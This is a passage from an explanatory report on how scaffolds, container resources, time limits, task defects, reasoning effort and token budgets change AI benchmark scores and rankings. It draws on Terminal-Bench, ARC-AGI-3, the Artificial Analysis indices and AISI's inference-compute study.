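The argument against a common scaffold is that it doesn't suit all models equally well. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning as part of the conversation, and its own products do the same. A scaffold that discards this reasoning harms a model that relies on it more than one that writes detailed notes. Switching from the standard scaffold to the adapter raised Gemini 4 Argon's score by 48 points, GPT-6.2 Astra's by 30 and Fable's by 17. The comparison is imperfect, because Fable could have gained at most 19 points before reaching 100%. Tailored scaffolds are also closer to what customers use.

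Replying to OpenAI, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out scaffolds that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings open to all API users (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). This rule prevents the most direct tuning to the test, but it doesn't make different companies' scores fully comparable, since one company may offer better general settings than another. Developers whose applications have to work with interchangeable models may not be able to use those settings at all.

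A scaffold can also give a model new abilities. The PRO-LONG scaffold let GPT-6 Astra run its own code, and the model wrote maze solvers and other programs for individual games. ARC Prize regards such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, especially because its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

The foundation now reports results for both the standard scaffold and the adapter. This serves readers with either question, but it is expensive. The twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra in the table above cost about $359,000.

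### Rankings of agents

Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index ranks combinations of model and scaffold. The *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes each row as "an agent variant, not a model", and different reasoning settings get separate rows.

Version 2.1, from November 2026, is the plain average of FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, which has 124 questions about how a project's code works. Agents attempt each task three times. The Intelligence Index uses the same FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench tasks but runs every model in one common scaffold instead of tailored ones, so the two rankings cover much of the same coding work under both setups.

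The Coding Agent Index covers 322 tasks, so small leads are uncertain. For an agent that scores 50% on each benchmark, the same rough method as for the Intelligence Index gives a standard error of 2.2 to 2.9 points. If two agents' results have a correlation of 0.5, a lead must be about 4 to 6 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% confidence level.

A complete agent's score can include work done by a second model. Some agents switch to another, often less capable model after a safety refusal, and the index scores the finished work like any other. If a refusal ends the attempt instead, the attempt scores zero. Artificial Analysis reports the share of attempts lost this way, so a rate of 2% means that these refusals lowered the agent's score by at most 2 points.

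An agent with web access may also find a published solution, and the index gives such attempts zero points. Claude Sonnet 5, running in Claude Code, checks for this by reading the full record of every successful attempt on Terminal-Bench.

An evaluator has to run the same model in several scaffolds to separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. Artificial Analysis does this with GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6 Luna, both at maximum effort. It serves GLM on its own machines, which removes most differences between API providers. The agent Devin CLI, however, runs both models on the servers of its maker, Cognition, so its results mix the effects of scaffold and hosting. Some scaffolds also run both models with settings published for GLM. If these settings suit GLM better, the results in those scaffolds understate Luna's performance.

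Arena puts the scaffold in a model's name. In March 2026, it added three OpenAI models to its Code Arena leaderboard with the label "codex-harness", which refers to the scaffold of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. GPT-5.5 followed in May and GPT-5.6 Sol on 10 July, both at xhigh effort. These entries are ranked alongside models without the label, so their ratings may include an advantage from Codex.

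On 31 July, Arena added GPT-5.6 Sol at the same effort without the label. Comparing the two entries gives a rough estimate of what Codex contributes, since Arena added them three weeks apart and they may have faced different opponents and prompts. If voters preferred the Codex version 55% of the time, the scaffold would add 35 Elo points, more than many gaps between neighbouring models. Arena's September entry for GPT-6 Astra had no scaffold label.

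## Terminal-Bench and the machine the test runs on

Besides a scaffold and an API provider, an agent needs a computer to work on, and that computer's memory, processors and time limits can determine whether a correct approach succeeds. Most of the evidence for this comes from Terminal-Bench, which makes up 10% of the Intelligence Index.

According to Epoch AI, a Terminal-Bench task is a folder with an instruction, a Docker environment and a test script. Docker runs programs in a container, which has its own files and software and a limited share of the machine's memory and processors. Inside the container, the agent may have to install packages, compile a program or train a small model, and the test script then checks the result. In version 2.0, released in November 2025, each of the 89 tasks has its own time limit and recommended amounts of memory and processing power.

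### One model at six resource levels

Anthropic found the problem when its own Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. For a resource such as memory, container software has one setting for the amount it guarantees and another for the limit at which it shuts the container down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The leaderboard's hosting service allowed such spikes.

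In February 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that measured the effect. The company ran the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks at six resource levels, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit.

| | Strict limit (1×) | Limit at 3× | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure errors | 5.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Score compared with the strict limit | – | About 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

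Raising resources to three times the recommended level cut the error rate by 3.7 percentage points but barely changed the score, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway.

Above the 3× limit, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt saved from a crash had succeeded, that would explain only 1.6 points of the rise. The rest must come from attempts that would not have crashed at the 3× limit but would still have failed. With more resources, the agent could install large packages, start demanding processes and run test suites that need a lot of memory.

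The task bn-fit-modify, which involves fitting a Bayesian network (a statistical model of how variables depend on one another), shows how a memory limit can favour one model over another. Some models begin by installing Python's standard data science packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any solution code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's built-in tools, which takes much less memory. With generous limits, both approaches can work.

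The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each. With five times the memory, the score was 1.54 points higher, or about 35 more successes in 2,270 attempts.

Anthropic found an effect in the same direction with other Claude models, though its size varied. It hasn't rigorously tested models from other developers. Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, provides some outside support. In early 2026, it repaired the containers of all 89 tasks to work properly with Claude Code. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites Z.ai's finding that these repairs alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. One repair added a small system package whose absence had crashed the agent.

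### Time limits and the time of day

Time limits affect difficulty as directly as memory limits do. In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs' agent OB-1 seemed to have taken first place on the original Terminal-Bench. OpenBlock Labs had given it 30 minutes for every task, although most tasks allowed five, so it had more time than allowed on 75 of the 80 tasks and less on three. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that the maintainers removed the entry, then restored it to first place after OpenBlock Labs submitted scores from runs with the correct limits.

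Buchanan and colleagues found that on version 2.1, a repaired edition of 2.0, more than half of all failed attempts ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code, though the two ran different models. These figures exclude attempts spoiled by infrastructure faults, about 27% of the total. The test script still checks the agent's work after a timeout, and 11.8% of timed-out attempts passed.

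At the standard time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own simple scaffold. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times the standard time, most of that gap closed, and the gap for GPT-5.4 mini fell from 30 points to 5. Much of the apparent scaffold effect was therefore a difference in speed, because the models could solve most of the same tasks in Terminus-2 but needed longer.

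The speed of the API matters for the same reason. If a task has a 15-minute limit, an agent gets 45 turns when the provider's servers are quiet and each turn takes 20 seconds, but only 30 turns when the servers are busy and each takes 30 seconds. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably for this reason, but it didn't measure the effect. It recommends spreading runs over several times and days. A developer can also avoid the problem by reserving hardware for its tests, which outside evaluators can't easily do.

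Some evaluators can pay for faster service instead. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) ran its Terminal-Bench tests on the "fast" service tier and disclosed this because of the benchmark's time limits. It didn't measure how much the faster service helped.

### Defects in 28 of 89 tasks

Buchanan and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found that some failures came from the tasks themselves. One AI agent collects the task files, records of earlier attempts and users' complaints. A second agent looks for defects, and a third runs the reference solution and challenges the second agent's conclusion. Maintainers then decide what to repair. The reported accuracy implies that the agents flagged 20 of the 28 tasks that the maintainers eventually repaired, along with 15 that they did not repair, so the maintainers' review was necessary.

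| Defect | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tests disagree | 16 | A test required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, but the instructions didn't mention this |
| Something outside the task changed after release | 12 | A new package version or a changed website broke the task |
| Too few resources or a faulty environment | 8 | A program ran out of memory while compiling on many processor cores at once |

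Some tasks had more than one defect. The maintainers released the repaired tasks as version 2.1 in May 2026, and the researchers compared 19 combinations of model and scaffold on both versions. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, at 12.1 points (Terminal-Bench, 2026).

Most of the improvement came from a few tasks. On polyglot-c-py, for example, the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80% once the test stopped rejecting valid solutions. The five tasks with the largest gains raised the average score by 3.4 points, and all 28 repairs together raised it by 4.2. Pass rates fell on ten of the 28 tasks. The largest drop, from 53% to 37%, was on a task whose test had accepted wrong answers because a faulty set-up left it without a correct one to compare against.

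The ranking changed much less than the scores did. The two versions had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.958, with a 95% interval from 0.881 to 0.979. Without ties, this correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of agents and d is how many places each one moved. For 19 agents, a value of 0.958 means that the squared moves add up to about 48, which is a typical move of 1.6 places. No agent moved more than three. Some of these moves may be due to chance, and the agents' wide range of ability raises the correlation.

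A test that rejects valid solutions lowers the scores of most strong agents by about the same number of points, so their order changes little. Weak agents lose fewer points because they rarely find a valid solution. The two weakest agents, both below 40%, scored lower after the repairs.

The version 2.0 ranking was therefore a fairly good guide to which agents were better, but the scores understated how many tasks most of them could do. By the researchers' fitted line, a score of 60% on version 2.0 corresponds to 64.5% on version 2.1. Anyone comparing an old model's 2.0 score with a new model's 2.1 score would mistake those 4.5 points for progress.

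How a maintainer repairs a task can also affect its difficulty. When a task's instructions and tests didn't match, Z.ai rewrote the instructions to state what the test checks, which can reveal part of the solution. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the test to accept any correct solution.

### How version 4.0 set its limits

In version 2.0, task contributors set the limits based on their own resource use, and some were too tight. Version 2.1 raised those limits to at least about 1.5 times what the reference solution and the test needed. This ensures that the reference solution fits, but an agent whose approach is slower or uses more memory could still exceed the limits.

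Version 3.0, released in July 2026, introduced 74 harder tasks, and its instructions state the agent's time limit. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), written by one of the benchmark's reviewers, reports that some tasks still failed because the time limit was too short.

For version 4.0, released in August, the maintainers adopted the method from Anthropic's experiment. They ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than needed, then chose settings that did not affect the final scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach. The maintainers also report repairing 19 tasks and removing eight: two that the latest models always solved, two that models refused to attempt, two with published solutions, and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems. Because the limits and the set of tasks had changed, every model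 had to be tested again.

The remaining errors are mostly refusals and answers that exceed the model's maximum output length. Claude Sonnet 5 was an exception because it still sometimes ran out of time. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. A setting that allows longer outputs might have prevented some of Sonnet 5's errors, but the maintainers had not switched it on.

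With such generous limits, an agent that finishes in ten minutes gets the same credit as one that takes seven hours. Version 4.0 therefore measures what agents can do with ample resources, but loses most of the information about efficiency that tight limits provided. Evaluators can also add their own limits, such as Artificial Analysis's cap of 500 turns.

### Anthropic's advice on small leads

Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points on agentic benchmarks unless the evaluation settings are documented and matched, because moderate differences in resources moved the score by almost 2 points, on top of an ordinary statistical error of 1 to 2 points.

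This threshold is reasonable for scores from two evaluators whose machines differ moderately. It is too low if the machines differ more, since Anthropic's scores varied by up to 6 points across setups. If one evaluator runs every model on the same machines, much of the hardware effect should cancel out, because more resources tend to raise all scores.

Running two agents on identical machines doesn't remove random variation from their scores. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists GPT-5.5 in Codex at 83.4% ± 2.2 points and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code at 83.1% ± 2.0 points. The margin for the difference between them is √(2.2² + 2.0²), or 3.0 points, so a lead would have to exceed 3 points to fall outside that margin.

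Version 4.0 has fewer tasks and wider margins. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 64.8% (±3.1) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 61.8% (±2.9). If these are 95% margins, as on the version 2.0 leaderboard, a lead must exceed 4.2 points to be statistically significant. The 3-point gap here would meet Anthropic's threshold but not this one. The margins also cover only variation between runs, not variation from the choice of tasks.

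Anthropic has a stake in this advice, because its models compete on these leaderboards and doubts about small leads help whichever developer is just behind. But the advice applies equally to Anthropic's own narrow leads, and the margins above support it without relying on Anthropic's data.

Anthropic's part in setting the limits could matter more. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's article, devised the calibration method for version 4.0 and ran the calibration experiments. Anthropic also helps pay for the leaderboard runs, as do OpenAI, Z.ai, SpaceX AI and the Laude Institute. Longer limits help agents that often run out of time, and on version 2.1 timeouts made up a larger share of failures in Claude Code than in the other scaffolds. The change may therefore have helped Claude models more than their rivals, but nobody has published a test that runs the same models on the version 4.0 tasks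 with both short and long limits. Another developer could run that test, because the maintainers have made the tasks and leaderboard data public.

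## Reasoning effort and token budgets

Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses time limits that no longer affect its scores. Few evaluators set token limits this way, so a model may fail a task only because it ran out of tokens. Five settings determine how much work a model can do on a task.

| Setting | What it controls | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | How much the model tends to reason before it replies | The evaluator picks a level, but the developer defines the levels |
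| Output cap | The most tokens in one reply, including reasoning | The developer sets the maximum, and the evaluator can choose less |
| Total token budget | All tokens the model reads and writes in one run | The evaluator |
| Number of attempts | Answers per run, or separate runs per task | The evaluator or the benchmark's rules |
| Context compaction | Whether a summary replaces older turns in a long run | The evaluator, through the scaffold |

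The output cap and the total budget can differ widely because an agent rereads the conversation at every turn, and an all-inclusive budget counts those tokens each time. An agent that writes 1,000 tokens per turn for 100 turns writes 100,000 tokens but reads almost 5 million. Without compaction, it would have to stop once the conversation filled its context window, even with most of its budget left.

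### One model at five effort levels

Artificial Analysis tests GPT-6 Astra at every effort level. In the table, the cost of output is the number of output tokens multiplied by OpenAI's price of $50 per million. The table doesn't include the cost of input.

| Effort | Intelligence Index | Output tokens, whole index | Cost of output | Minutes per task | Wait before the answer starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
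| low | 43 | 10.3 million | $515 | 3.1 | 3 seconds |
| medium | 52 | 18.2 million | $910 | 6.6 | 6 seconds |
| high | 55 | 25.6 million | $1,280 | 8.0 | 37 seconds |
| xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | $1,615 | 9.4 | 97 seconds |
| max | 57 | 54.3 million | $2,715 | 19.2 | 200 seconds |

Going from low to medium effort adds 9 points and uses 7.9 million more output tokens. Going from xhigh to max adds only 2 points, uses 22 million more tokens, and doubles the time per task. By the rough estimate given earlier, a lead on this index has to reach 2 or 3 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, so the top three levels are hard to tell apart by score, although their waiting times differ clearly.

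With input included, Astra costs $6.24 per task at max effort. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives full costs for an earlier version of the index, from $0.82 per task at low effort to $3.26 at max. Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 53 at max effort on that version, but Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 78,000. "Max" is the top of each developer's own range, so two models at max effort may do very different amounts of reasoning.

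The effort level can also affect which rivals a model beats. At max effort, Claude Opus 5 led AA-Briefcase in July with 1,720 Elo points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026). It scored 1,693 at xhigh and 1,606 at high, both still ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 1,574. The Decoder reports that it scored 1,470 at medium, behind GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort, and 1,223 at low, behind the open-weight GLM-5.2 at max. Opus 5 cost $17.79 per task at max and $14.26 at xhigh, a difference of $3.53, and the 27-point gap between the two settings implies that judges would prefer the max-effort work about 54% of the time.

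### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) measures how scores change when models get far more tokens than usual. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

Their main experiment covered five benchmarks and six models: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. They added existing results from two cybersecurity tests, which brought the total to seven benchmarks and 12 models. In the main experiment, every model worked in the same simple scaffold at a high effort level, with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per reply. The researchers made three changes to the usual set-up:

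- a larger total budget, of 5 to 30 million tokens per run in the main experiment and up to 100 million in the cybersecurity tests
- compaction once the conversation exceeded 130,000 tokens
- up to 999 submissions per run, though a run ended early if the model gave equivalent answers three times in a row

Each model attempted each task ten times. In five of these runs, it received feedback after every submission on whether the answer was right, or a partial score if the task came from HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. In the other five, it received only confirmation that the scaffold had saved its answer.

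The table shows the average gain between the largest budget in common use (the usual budget) and the study's budget. The last column divides that gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two, log₁₀(study's budget/usual budget).

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget | Budget in the study | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
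| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (Hard) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench's gain was small mostly because its usual budget was already so large that the study raised it by only 37%, from 7.3 million tokens to 10 million. All six models were still improving at 10 million. Per tenfold increase in budget, Terminal-Bench gained nearly as much as FrontierMath, although a slope from such a short range is only a rough guide. The 7.3 million tokens correspond to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, while the median limit was 15 minutes.

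AISI's summary of the work, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. This is very different from the paper's figure, but the two are compatible because most of the improvement came before the point where the paper's measurements begin.

The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 public problems, so each problem counts for 8.3 points and the average gain equals about one and a half problems. Some of these problems may also have been in the newer models' training data.

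In the cybersecurity tests, all ten models that attempted a set of 71 short exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens.

### Why the gains differ

McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help when a model can use them to search, revise and check its work. On FrontierMath, a model can write a program to test a conjecture, find that it fails and try another approach. A model answering a medical question on HealthBench has no comparable test to run, and all six models stopped improving on that benchmark within the usual 16,000 tokens.

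SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks, lets an agent run code. But its usual token budget was already large, and models mostly settled on an answer before using up the new token budget. Of the runs without feedback, 92% ended because the model kept repeating itself and 8% because it ran out of tokens. On Terminal-Bench, about a third of runs without feedback ran out of tokens.

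The researchers can't exclude other explanations for the HealthBench results. The models may lack the medical knowledge, the LLM judge may not give better answers higher scores, or the scaffold may be a poor fit for the task.

The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is harder to explain, because the models had no tools there either, but it came largely from letting them answer repeatedly. McFadyen and colleagues gave full credit if any submission in a run was right, and models kept finding new correct answers for 12 or 13 submissions. They had removed the multiple-choice questions, where a model could have tried every option. Repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 without it.

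Part of the gain is therefore unavailable to ordinary users, who don't know which of 13 answers to a hard question is correct. When the researchers scored only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, results fell on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that reached a correct answer stayed with it. Feedback on correctness is more realistic for software, where a developer may already have tests, than for an open question in history or medicine.

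An evaluator can also divide a budget among several independent runs. The researchers compared one long run with ten runs of a tenth the length, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the solve rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, from 66% to 72% on Terminal-Bench, and by about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. But GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run.

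Counting a task as solved if any run succeeds raises the expected score as the number of runs increases. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent run has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten runs, though its pass@1 is still 20%. Published scores that count any success are therefore not comparable with the pass@1 scores in the Intelligence Index.

### Faster progress at larger budgets

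Newer models made better use of large token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues compared model generations on their five main benchmarks and the short cybersecurity exercises. Later models could solve more tasks on all six, and they solved those tasks more reliably on all but HealthBench. They needed fewer tokens per solved task on only four, so the improvement came more from solving harder problems than from using fewer tokens.

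A small fixed budget can hide this kind of progress. AISI estimated 80% time horizons, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, on its short cybersecurity tasks. At the frontier, the horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If the horizon doubled every five months at the small budget, it would double every 5/1.6 = 3.1 months at the large one. Over a year, it would grow about fivefold at the small budget and about fourteenfold at the large one.

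The budget affects the trend because long tasks need more tokens. AISI looked for the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. That number grew roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long took between five and ten times as many tokens. An older model that can manage only ten-minute tasks rarely reaches a limit of 2.5 million tokens, but a newer model reaches it on the long tasks that would distinguish it from the older one.

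AISI had found the same pattern in earlier tests with the AI security company Irregular. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that newer models kept improving at budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while older ones gained less. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. But the evidence about faster progress comes only from cybersecurity, where an agent can often tell at once whether an attempt has worked. A similar analysis of HealthBench would probably show no such effect.

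### Two models whose curves cross

Token budgets can change model rankings because some models gain more than others from a larger budget. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) tested four open-weight models on three benchmarks with seven output caps, from 64 to 4,096 tokens. The leading model changed with the cap on all three benchmarks.

Their results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, give a clear example.

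| Output cap | Llama 3.3 70B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 62.4% | 48.6% |
| 512 tokens | 76.6% | 79.2% |
| 1,024 tokens | 80.2% at most | 92.3% |

Llama leads by 13.8 points at 256 tokens and trails by 2.6 at 512. If both scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the cap, the curves cross at

B = B₁ × (B₂/B₁)^(a/(a + b))

where a is the first model's lead at the smaller cap B₁ and b is the second model's lead at the larger cap B₂. Here this gives 256 × 2^(13.8/16.4), or about 460 tokens. An evaluator who allowed 400 tokens would rank Llama first, and one who allowed 500 would rank gpt-oss first, with the same models and questions. The 2.6-point lead at 512 tokens could be chance, but the leads at 256 and 1,024 are far too large for that.

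Unfinished answers explain much of this. Guedes de Souza and Panisson counted an answer as wrong if the cap cut it off, which favours models that write briefly. Even at 4,096 tokens, Qwen-3 32B failed to finish 60% of its answers on GPQA Diamond, compared with 0.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. On the competition problems of MATH-500, gpt-oss led at 4,096 tokens with 71%, but Qwen led with 87% on the problems that all four models finished. The first ranking may matter to someone who pays for every token, while someone who wants the most capable model may care about the second.

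Their caps are tiny by current standards, since Artificial Analysis allows 16,384 output tokens even for models that don't reason, so the order of these four models is of little use for choosing a frontier model. But the order of frontier models can change in the same way. When Claude Opus 5 took the lead on the Intelligence Index in July, Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that at lower effort levels it was slightly behind the GPT-5.6 family at the same cost per task.

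### When more reasoning lowers a score

More tokens don't always help. "Humanity's Last Exam" reported that accuracy peaked at about 16,000 reasoning tokens per answer, so McFadyen and colleagues used that limit for each reply. They also found that on HealthBench, models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

Scores also occasionally fall as effort rises. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the model at 38, 43, 47 and 50 for the levels from low to xhigh, but at 49 for max. On an older version of the index, Artificial Analysis had measured 65 at xhigh and 66 at max. Both differences are small enough to be chance, so they don't show that maximum effort harms Fable 5.1. Moving from xhigh to max adds very little to the score but raises the cost, which went from $2.72 to $3.76 per task on the older version. The reversal on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra scored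 twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort, was much larger but occurred in a scaffold that discarded the model's reasoning.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson report that between 4% and 26% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark, went from right to wrong at some point as the cap rose. The highest rate, for Llama 3 8B on GPQA Diamond, fell from 26% to 19% when they counted only finished answers. They attribute the remaining cases to overthinking, in which further reasoning leads a model away from a correct answer.

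Their design gives little support to the overthinking explanation. The cap only determines where the provider cuts off the text, and it isn't part of the model's input unless the prompt mentions it. The researchers also set the temperature to 0, which should make a model write the same text every time, so an answer finished within 512 tokens should be identical with a cap of 1,024. If it changes anyway, a likelier cause is small variation in the provider's computations, which can alter the text even at temperature 0. That would also explain why the affected questions overlapped by only 6% to 14% between models. A better test of overthinking would change the reasoning effort itself and repeat each question many times.

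### Separate entries, best scores and labels

Artificial Analysis lists each effort level as a separate entry, so readers can see how much more reasoning effort a higher score takes, although people usually quote the score for maximum effort. The ECI keeps only a model's best result on each benchmark, so it can't show that trade-off.

Arena puts the effort level in the name of some entries. Its agent leaderboard, for example, listed "GPT-5.5 xHigh" in July, as The Decoder reported. The label identifies what people voted on, but those votes don't measure how the model would have done at another effort level. Arena would need thousands more votes to rate every level of every model.

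GPT-6 Astra scores 52 on the Intelligence Index at medium effort, its default. Its score of 57 comes from a higher effort setting, which is slower and more expensive.

### Points or curves

McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of scores against token use instead of a score at one budget, and comparing model generations at equal budgets across a wide range. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is only a lower limit on what the model can do. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 talk at the machine learning conference ICML, Noam Brown also proposed plotting performance against computing power, arguing that single numbers obscure trends in capability and safety.

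An evaluator can draw such a curve by running each task once with the largest budget and noting when the model first succeeds, as McFadyen and colleagues did. Running the whole test again at each setting also works but takes more compute. For GPT-6 Astra, testing all five effort levels took 141 million output tokens, 2.6 times as many as testing max effort alone.

A curve that takes its small-budget scores from runs with a large token budget can understate how well a model would do with fewer tokens. A model given 10 million tokens may explore at length before it submits anything, though it might have answered quickly if told it had only 1 million. The curve then exaggerates the benefit of the larger budget.

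*The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) plots the best score attainable at each cost if an ideal selector chose among 21 models and several runs for every question. At the cost of the best single model, this selector would make 82% fewer errors than that model. But the figure assumes a judge that costs nothing and always recognises the right answer, and most of the researchers work at Martian, a company whose business is choosing between models. The researchers also report that picking the model with the best results on each question, from ten runs or fewer, overstated accuracy by up to 8.7%. Any curve that keeps the best of several attempts needs a correction, because some of those results are due to luck.

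### The case for a fixed budget

AISI acknowledges that fixed limits make tests affordable and comparable. When each doubling of the token budget adds the same number of points, each point costs more than the last. AISI's runs with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so five runs on each of 70 tasks would cost around $3,500 per model. A government institute can afford that, but the total grows quickly with dozens of models, several effort levels and more expensive benchmarks.

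Testing a model with a small budget can also be the right choice. Many customers won't use an hour of computing time on a routine request, and a score at a modest budget shows the performance they will get. It also indicates what someone with little money could do with the model, which matters for judging the risk of misuse.

A fixed limit still needs revision as models improve, and scores are comparable only while the limit stays the same. Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the turn limit on its office-work test, GDPval-AA, from 100 to 250 in June to allow for longer tasks.

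Irregular proposes choosing the budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose ten attempts at $2 each produce one success, ten at $6 produce five, and ten at $15 produce six. The cost per success is $20, $12 and $25, respectively. The middle budget is the most economical, but it misses the sixth success, so an evaluator measuring the limit of a model's abilities would still need the largest one.

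### Spending as much as a person would cost

In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, Joel Becker of METR instead proposes letting an AI model spend tokens until its performance stops improving or, where cost matters, until it has spent more than a person would cost for the same task. On WeirdML, a person would probably need a few hours per task, or hundreds of dollars of labour, while AI agents spend a few dollars at most. Becker expects recent models would do much better, and might even saturate the benchmark, if they could spend about as much as a person would cost.

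Comparisons with people often have the same imbalance. In PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce machine learning papers, people with doctorates scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. Becker writes that the time difference was reasonable in April 2025 because the best models at the time stopped improving after a few hours.

Spending more may not raise a model's score if the model stops early. On PostTrainBench, agents have ten hours to improve a small language model, but several models stopped after two to four hours on average, so a larger budget wouldn't have changed their scores. The evaluator would have had to get them to continue, for instance with a scaffold that starts new attempts and keeps the best one. That works on tasks where the agent can see its own score, such as those in METR's RE-Bench, but much less well where results are hard to check.

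Becker calls it reasonable for benchmark authors to keep token budgets small because of the expense, but thinks this harms the science of evaluation. METR doesn't yet know which kinds of tasks stop benefiting from more tokens.

### Larger tasks or more compute per task

Rising token use has led some researchers to worry that recent progress depends on increasingly expensive runs. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Greenblatt, 2026) argues that this worry conflates two possible causes. Models may be using more tokens because they complete longer tasks, or because they use more tokens on tasks of the same length.

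A model's cost as a share of the human cost for the same task shows whether its gains depend on relatively higher spending. Suppose a person charges $100 an hour and a model completes a one-hour task for $5, or 5% of the human cost. If its successor completes an eight-hour task for $40, the share is still 5%, and such progress could continue without making AI less economical than human labour. If the successor instead needs $50 to complete a one-hour task that the first model couldn't do, the share has risen to 50%, and one more doubling would make the model as expensive as the person.

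Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, but he illustrates the argument with invented data. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that in METR's data, the cost curves of successive OpenAI models mostly cross, so the newer model is cheaper for some task lengths and more expensive for others. Greenblatt answered that METR drew those curves by cutting runs off early, which understates what a model could do if it worked towards a small budget from the start, and Ord accepted this objection. It also applies to the cheaper kind of curve described above, so settling the dispute would take separate runs designed for each budget.

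AISI's figures fit Greenblatt's first kind of progress. A person paid $50 an hour would cost $700 for a 14-hour task, while AISI's most expensive runs with up to 50 million tokens cost less than $60. Those runs used models from 2025, and failed attempts add to the cost of each success, but even at that higher budget the models were far cheaper than the people they were compared with.

### Limits that evaluators don't publish

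Readers can't apply any of these standards if an evaluator doesn't state its limits. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that reported results on the five main benchmarks, including developers' announcements, research papers and leaderboards. Of these, 69% didn't state a token budget, 77% didn't state a time limit and 93% didn't state a turn limit. Nearly half didn't state how many answers a model could submit per run.

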